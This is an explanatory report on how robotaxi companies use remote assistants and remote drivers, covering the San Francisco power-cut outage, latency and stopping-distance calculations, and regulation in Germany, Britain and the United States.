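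SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Waymo eventually suspended its robotaxi service. Its crews and tow trucks retrieved about 60 cars, and emergency workers moved two more.

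Queueing arithmetic shows how a system that usually answers within seconds can fail so badly. With the earlier figures of 70 agents and 30 seconds per request, the agents are busy 36% of the time on an ordinary day if each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour.

Suppose that 1,000 of those cars are in a blackout, and that each drives for three minutes before it needs confirmation at another dark signal. The other 2,000 cars still send one request an hour each. If agents answered promptly, the cars in the blackout would send about 17,000 requests an hour. The agents can handle 8,400 an hour in total, which leaves 6,400 for the blackout, or one per car every 9.4 minutes. Each car in the blackout would drive for three of those minutes and stand still for the other 6.4.

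The table repeats the calculation with more agents or fewer requests. All the figures are invented, and real waits would vary around these averages.

| Agents on duty | Driving time between requests | Time stopped for each request |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 3 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| 140 | 3 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 70 | 6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| 70 | 12 minutes | 0.5 minutes |

Doubling the staff would remove most of the delay, but Waymo would have to find 70 more trained people within minutes. Waymo's main fix instead reduces the number of requests, which requires no extra staff. A fleet update gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Because a person then checks fewer of those crossings, the update is an improvement only if the software handles them well by itself.

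Waymo also told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had improved its staffing for major incidents and set up a system for prioritizing problems. Its representatives said it could add agents as demand rises, but they would not give the number of extra staff or say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

More agents would not have solved every problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and an agent cannot advise a car that has lost its connection. Stalled cars also blocked one another. A resident told Fortune (2025) that he had seen five Waymos crowding one junction. Stanford CIS, a technology law centre at Stanford Law School, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if agents treat each car as a separate case.

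Many cars will need help at the same time when a failure affects a whole city, though Waymo described the scale of the San Francisco power cut as a unique challenge. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a long-standing critic of the industry's safety claims, argued that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

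### Seven companies' answers to a senator

In February 2026, Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies developing driverless vehicles. His office published its findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The table combines the report's latency figures with the locations the companies gave in their letters.

| Company | Where assistants work | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
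|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | Not given |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Not given |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan | 150 ms | Not given |
| Waymo | Philippines | 250 ms | Not given |
| Zoox | United States | Not given | 333 ms |

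Markey's office calls the differences a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. A delay that would be dangerous for someone steering a car may be harmless for someone telling a stationary car which lane is closed. It would be more informative to know how long cars wait for a person, especially when many need help, but the survey produced no figures for that.

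All seven companies refused to disclose how often people intervene. McNamara called the figures trade secrets that would reveal Waymo's engineering progress to competitors. May Mobility argued that companies define their measures differently, so publishing the figures could mislead people. That is a sensible objection to comparing the present figures, but a regulator could solve this by setting a single definition. Motional disclosed only a change in the mix of requests. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026.

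Working conditions also vary between companies. Aurora's assistants for driverless lorries work 12-hour shifts (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility's assistants work shifts of under eight hours and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time. Handling time matters because a slow answer can leave a car blocking traffic, but pressure to be quick may lead to mistakes like the one in Austin.

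Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of assistants had no US driving licence. Its agents in the Philippines hold local licences and receive training in the road rules of the places they serve. Markey's office considers this an inadequate substitute for a US driving test. A licence requirement might help with signs and laws that differ between countries, such as school bus rules, but it would not stop agents who know the rule from misreading a video.

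### Advice or control

Waymo says that its agents give advice and never drive. McNamara, a former naval aviator, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from beginning to end, because Waymo's agents answer a single question and move on. Changing Lanes, a newsletter about transport, defends the distinction on the grounds that the system treats the agent as a trusted source of information but remains responsible for what it does. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, examined Waymo's programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed an industry code for remote assistance. (Tesla, by contrast, told Markey that its staff can drive a robotaxi remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.)

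Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that all robotaxis have remote drivers, whatever companies call them. He considers the important question to be whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

Waymo has the better case on the definition, because nobody in Michigan steered the car in Austin or pressed its accelerator. But the definition covers only who performs the driving task. The agent's answer still determined whether the car stayed where it was or passed the bus, so calling that answer advice does not make a mistake in it less serious.

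Koopman's test is more useful for judging safety, and some of the evidence under it favours Waymo. The company told Markey that over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Agents were answering requests throughout those miles, so the figure measures the cars and agents together. But it leaves out blocked ambulances and illegal passes that hurt no one. It also comes mostly from ordinary days, when agents could respond within seconds.

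### Rules for remote assistants

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Some companies face narrower requirements. Zoox, which builds robotaxis without conventional controls, operates under a federal exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and sets conditions for training and reporting. His office also says that Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and was preparing a bill to set standards for where assistants work, their qualifications, latency and what companies must report.

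California regulates more of the work. Zoox trains its assistants to meet a requirement of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, and Nuro reports that the department reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to the company's permits. Since 1 July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has also required companies to run a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a human operator within 30 seconds; during the power cut, the 911 dispatcher waited more than 50 minutes.

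The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency workers, not to requests from cars, and the operator who answers may not be able to move the vehicle. San Francisco's fire department told the March hearing that remote staff sometimes could not, so firefighters had to move it themselves. The day before the hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer got into the Waymo and drove it out of the way.

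## Remote driving over a network

Unlike Waymo's agents, a remote driver controls the car directly, so any delay in the connection affects how the car moves. Two companies use remote driving for very different jobs.

Staff at Vay, a Berlin car-sharing company, remotely drive empty hire cars to customers from a control centre. The customers then drive the cars by hand. The advantage is that remote drivers, unlike delivery drivers who travel in the car, don't need transport back to base or to the next car, according to *Remote Driving* (2023), the Law Commission of England and Wales's advice to the British government. Vay (2025) reports that remote driving in Germany used to require individual exemption permits. Under rules in force since 1 December 2025, the company will be able to deliver cars to customers' doors there, according to heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive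 on public roads*.

In its letter to Markey, quoted by Futurism, Tesla says it reserves remote driving of its robotaxis for rare cases, as a "final escalation maneuver" after every other kind of help has failed. Operators in Austin or Palo Alto may then drive the car at up to 10 mph to get it out of an awkward position.

### From the camera to the wheels

A camera on the car records a frame of video, and a computer compresses it so that a mobile connection can carry it. The network sends it to the control centre, where another computer decompresses it and displays it on a screen. The remote driver sees it, decides what to do and moves a wheel or pedal. The network sends that command back to the car, and the steering or brakes respond. The driver sees the result only when later frames reach the screen.

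This table divides a total delay of 300 milliseconds between the steps, leaving out the driver's own reaction. The figures are invented.

| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| Camera records a frame | 30 ms |
| Encoding | 30 ms |
| Network, car to driver | 60 ms |
| Decoding and display | 40 ms |
| Network, driver to car | 40 ms |
| Steering or brakes respond | 100 ms |

In this example the network causes only a third of the delay, so 200 milliseconds would remain even with a perfect network. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared steering commands with a real car's response over about 250 seconds of driving. The delay was mostly low but reached 750 milliseconds. The paper likewise attributes the steering response largely to the car's control system and steering mechanism.

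### How far the car travels first

In 300 milliseconds, a car moves 4.2 metres at 50 km/h and 1.3 metres at 10 mph. The next table adds one second for the driver to react and then hard braking at 8 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Reaction (1 s) | Delay (0.3 s) | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 4.5 m | 1.3 m | 1.2 m | 7 m |
| 50 km/h | 13.9 m | 4.2 m | 12.1 m | 30 m |
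| 80 km/h | 22.2 m | 6.7 m | 30.9 m | 60 m |

The delay reduces the distance left for braking, even though it is short compared with the driver's reaction time. If a driver in the car at 50 km/h could only just stop before hitting a pedestrian, a remote driver with the same reaction time would start braking 4.2 metres later and hit the pedestrian at about 29 km/h.

At 10 mph, the car would cover the whole distance to the pedestrian during the delay and hit them without slowing. Tesla's speed limit makes a collision less severe, but the delay still matters. An operator moving a robotaxi through a crowd would have to drive much slower than 10 mph.

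### Steady and unsteady delay

Delay also makes a car harder to steer. A remote driver who sees the car drifting left steers right, but the next few frames still show it drifting because they were captured before the correction took effect. If the driver then steers further right, the car has swung too far by the time the video shows the result. Bainbridge's novice operators overshot in much the same way.

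A simple model shows when this happens. Let *y* be the car's distance from the middle of its lane and *τ* the total delay, including the driver's own. The driver moves the car back at a rate proportional to the error that was there *τ* seconds ago:

d*y*/d*t* = −*k* · *y*(*t* − *τ*)

Here *k* is the strength of the driver's corrections. If *kτ* is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the car returns to the middle without overshooting. Above 1/e it overshoots, and above π/2 (about 1.57) each swing is bigger than the last. Real steering is harder because turning the wheel changes the car's direction first and its position only afterwards.

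In this model, a driver can adapt to a long delay if it stays the same. With a total delay *τ* of 0.6 seconds and a correction strength *k* of 0.6 per second, *kτ* is 0.36 and the car does not overshoot. If the delay were always 1.1 seconds, the driver could avoid overshooting by making corrections about half as strong, though the car would take longer to return to the middle. But if the delay jumps from 0.6 to 1.1 seconds without warning, *kτ* rises to 0.66 and the car overshoots. The driver can avoid this only by always steering gently enough for the longest delay.

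Jitter is variation in the delay. Mobile connections are prone to it, for example when the signal weakens or the car switches from one radio technology to another. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which remote control worked better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones. Slight variation around a short delay should do little harm, because *kτ* stays low. Engineers can also even out the delay by holding back frames that arrive early, but the driver then sees every frame with close to the worst delay.

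### What tests of remote drivers have found

The 300-millisecond figure that worried staff in Senator Edward J. Markey's office comes from a simulator experiment. In *Teleoperation*, Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues (2019) studied how 28 people drove with delays in several scenarios and how demanding they found the task. Latency worsened their driving and affected how they felt about it. Twenty-eight people are too few to establish a delay that 99% of drivers could handle. No single limit would suit every speed either, since a delay that is harmless in a car park may cause a crash on a main road.

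The researchers who measured the 750-millisecond steering delay considered their system safe below 20 km/h. At that speed, a car moves 4.2 metres during the delay, as far as a car at 50 km/h moves in 300 milliseconds. The distance a car travels during the delay is therefore a better way to compare remote-driving systems than the delay alone. However, the researchers chose their speed limit by judgement after a short drive, which does not establish that 4.2 metres is a safe distance.

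*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses 183 occasions on the streets of Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car had to intervene because of how the remote driver was driving. The researchers graded the interventions by severity and looked for harsh driving events that made them more likely. They call for better training, lower latency and better feedback through the remote drivers' hands, which the system partly replaces with information on a screen.

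Like the Autopilot crash records, a count of interventions does not show how controllable the cars were, and some interventions may have been unnecessary. But the remote drivers were already driving and had no automation to rely on, so the kind of complacency Parasuraman studied is unlikely to explain most of their failures.

Remote drivers lack some of the information available to a driver in the car. The Law Commission notes that they may struggle to judge depth from a flat picture and cannot feel the car accelerate, or notice through the steering wheel and brakes that the road is icy. They may also feel as if they are playing a video game, because a crash cannot hurt them. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) and *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) add that latency and poor video make it harder to keep track of what is happening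 around the car.

A wider or sharper picture would help with some of this, but sending the extra data can increase the delay. More displays can also give the driver too much to take in. *Learning from Disengagements* suggests choosing the roads and conditions for remote driving based on what the drivers can manage, as well as what the equipment can do.

An employer can supervise remote drivers far more closely than anyone supervises private motorists. Developers told the Law Commission that well-trained, closely monitored professionals would drive better than today's drivers. That may be true of drink-driving and phone use, but supervision cannot let a remote driver feel an icy road.

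### Taking over a moving car

Vay's remote drivers start with a parked car, and Tesla's usually start with one that is stuck. Taking over a moving car is a different task. Zhang and colleagues collected hundreds of take-over times from people inside the car, but there appear to be no published times for remote drivers.

Those in-car times averaged 2.72 seconds. Adding a system delay of 0.3 seconds suggests a minimum of about 3 seconds for a remote driver, or 42 metres at 50 km/h. This is optimistic if the remote driver was not already watching. Someone in the driver's seat can look up and see the whole road, and has felt the car turning and slowing. A remote driver may have to open the video and work out which way the car is heading and how fast. If that takes 10 seconds, the car travels 139 metres in that time. The steering may also be unsteady for a while afterwards, as it was in the experiment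 by Merat and colleagues.

If the car is stopped, it travels no distance during the same 10 seconds. The remote driver can look in every direction, check the delay and test the brakes before going faster than walking pace. The main drawback is that the car may block traffic in the meantime, which matters if it has stopped in front of an ambulance.

German law requires preparations for remote driving that suit a parked car much better than a moving one. Under the transport ministry's ordinance on remotely driven vehicles, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, 2025), the driver must log in with a personal key and confirm readiness before taking control. By then, the equipment must have passed a check for faults, and the control station must have confirmed that the driver is fit to drive.

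### When the link fails

If the connection fails completely, the remote driver cannot control the car. The car cannot immediately distinguish a lost command from a late one, so it has to wait briefly before it reacts.

Suppose a remotely driven car loses its link, waits half a second and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared with its wheels straight. From 50 km/h, it stops after 31 metres. If the road began to bend with a radius of 100 metres just as the link failed, the car stops 4.8 metres off course, which is more than the width of a lane. From 10 mph, it stops within 5 metres and is about 11 centimetres off course on the same bend. Low speed therefore helps far more with a lost link than with an ordinary delay.

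The Law Commission describes three ways for the car to stop:

- It brakes while continuing on its current path, which seems acceptable only in limited settings, such as straight roads at very low speed.
- It follows its lane while it stops, and brakes harder if it detects something ahead. It will not cross into oncoming traffic, but another vehicle may hit it from behind.
- It drives to the next suitable stopping place and pulls in.

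Some respondents to the commission wanted the law to require the third option. Others wanted developers to show that their system was safe enough for the roads it used. The second view makes sense for a car leaving a car park slowly, but at higher speeds the car must at least be able to follow its lane. A car driven remotely at those speeds therefore needs a good deal of automation, even if a person does all the driving on an ordinary trip.

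A robotaxi already has that automation, but Tesla's operators step in when the automation cannot solve a problem. If the link then fails with the car halfway across a junction, stopping may leave it in danger. The car should at least be able to determine whether finishing the crossing is safer.

The German ordinance requires a safety concept that follows both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. A remote driver adds nothing to controllability, as ISO 26262 uses the term, once the link has failed. Two separate mobile connections help only if the same event does not cut off both. The San Francisco power cut showed that one event can disrupt mobile networks for many cars at once.

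### Germany, Britain and the American states

Germany has set numbers for most of these problems. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr caps remote driving at 80 km/h and sets a threshold of 0.2 seconds for the combined delay from the camera to the remote driver's screen and from the driver's controls to the parts that steer and brake the car. The threshold excludes the time those parts take to respond, so a car like the one in the 5G test could meet it and still steer late.

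If the total delay *L* exceeds 0.2 seconds, the driver must slow from speed *v* to

*v* × 0.2/*L*,

which keeps the distance the car covers during the delay the same as before. At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.25 seconds means slowing to 40. If the delay has not improved by then, the calculation starts again from the new speed and gives 32 km/h, then 26. A brief disturbance costs little time, while a lasting one gradually brings the car almost to a halt.

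The vehicle must detect a lost connection and reach a minimal risk condition by itself without endangering others. It also needs separate emergency braking and, on motorways, lane-keeping assistance. For cars and vans, the forward view must cover at least 210 degrees horizontally. The control station must reproduce the sounds around the vehicle, and the remote driver must not be able to turn them off. Remote drivers take a breath test before each shift, and the vehicle must stop if the driver no longer responds to attention warnings. Each remote driver may drive only one vehicle at a time.

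The Law Commission thought too little was known to write fixed rules, so it proposed that each company submit a safety case for its own service.

| | Germany's ordinance | Law Commission's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Slower above 0.2 s | Company must show the network is adequate |
| Speed | At most 80 km/h | No general figure |
| Lost link | Car must stop safely by itself | Company must show how it reduces the risk |
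| Driver abroad | Forbidden | Forbidden until countries agree on enforcement |
| Permission | For each vehicle and operating area | For the organisation |
| Status | In force until 30 November 2030 | Advice only |

A safety case can suit a slow delivery service or a motorway lorry better than a single set of numbers can, but the regulator must be able to tell a good argument from a weak one. Germany's approach is easier to check, but its numbers may prove too strict or too lax.

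The commission also wanted crash victims to receive compensation without proving who was at fault. Otherwise, someone hit by a vehicle that had lost its connection might have to sue the remote-driving company, the network provider and the software developer while each blamed the others. It wanted organisations, rather than drivers, to be responsible for what drivers cannot know about or control. That would protect remote drivers from taking the blame for a system's failures, a role Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

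According to the Law Commission's project page, *Remote driving*, existing law neither prohibits nor expressly allows remote driving. As a short-term remedy, the commission proposed banning it beyond the remote driver's line of sight unless the car carries a safety driver or has a special exemption.

In *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, published in December 2025, the government asked for evidence on remote driving and suggested three uses: moving a broken-down automated vehicle to the roadside at low speed, helping one through a situation it cannot handle, and driving a lorry between a depot and the motorway where its automation works. All three support self-driving vehicles, so a service like Vay's, which uses ordinary hire cars, appears to fall outside the plan. TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched* reports that the government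 aimed to have its regulations in place from the second half of 2027, after another consultation.

Rules on remote driving differ across the United States. A Florida statute published by FindLaw lets an automated vehicle run with nobody aboard while a teleoperation system is engaged, and that provision sets no limit on speed or delay. In the District of Columbia, companies testing automated vehicles may ask for permission to use a remote operator, according to IIHS's *Highly automated vehicles*.

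California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules include new standards for remote staff (Used Car News, *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*). The DMV changed its definitions of "remote driver" and "remote assistant" to match SAE International's after companies objected to its earlier wording (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*).

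The boundary between those two roles can be very fine. In the Law Commission's view, a person who tells a car to stop is not driving if the car then finds its own way to the roadside. If the car simply brakes in its lane, the person is driving, because pressing the button has the same effect as pressing the brake. The commission therefore wanted one set of rules for companies that perform both roles.

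### One driver per car, or help in an emergency

A remote driver is better placed to keep control when they drive only one car, start from a standstill and stay at a limited speed. They have followed the traffic since the trip began and do not have to be called in. Giving each car its own remote driver need not be expensive for Vay, because the customer does most of the driving. If each delivery takes 10 minutes, one remote driver can deliver up to six cars an hour, one at a time.

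Some developers need a person who can step in at higher speeds. The Law Commission notes that some automated vehicles have no driver's seat or controls, so a remote safety driver may be the only way to test them. In the Tempe crash, an attentive driver would have had 1.9 to 2.6 seconds to start braking and still stop in time. A delay of 0.3 seconds would have left 1.6 to 2.3 seconds, still longer than the attentive drivers in the BMW study needed. A remote safety driver who was watching the road might therefore have saved Herzberg, if the video had shown her clearly in the dark and the connection had not dropped.

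A remote operator would have had the same monotonous job as Vasquez and a worse view of the road. An operator responsible for ten cars could not have watched the road ahead of each one, and one alerted by the car 0.2 seconds before impact could not have responded in time. Emergency intervention at speed is plausible only if one person watches each car continuously, which removes most of the saving from removing the driver. Even then, the car must be able to avoid a collision without help, because the link may fail just when the operator needs to intervene.

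It is less certain that one remote driver per car is safe at 80 km/h, the German limit. That is four times the speed that the 5G researchers considered safe for their system, though the German ordinance requires much better equipment. The ordinance also requires each operator to pay for independent research into the effects on road safety and on the remote drivers. The final reports are due three years after a vehicle's registration, so the first is unlikely to appear before December 2028.
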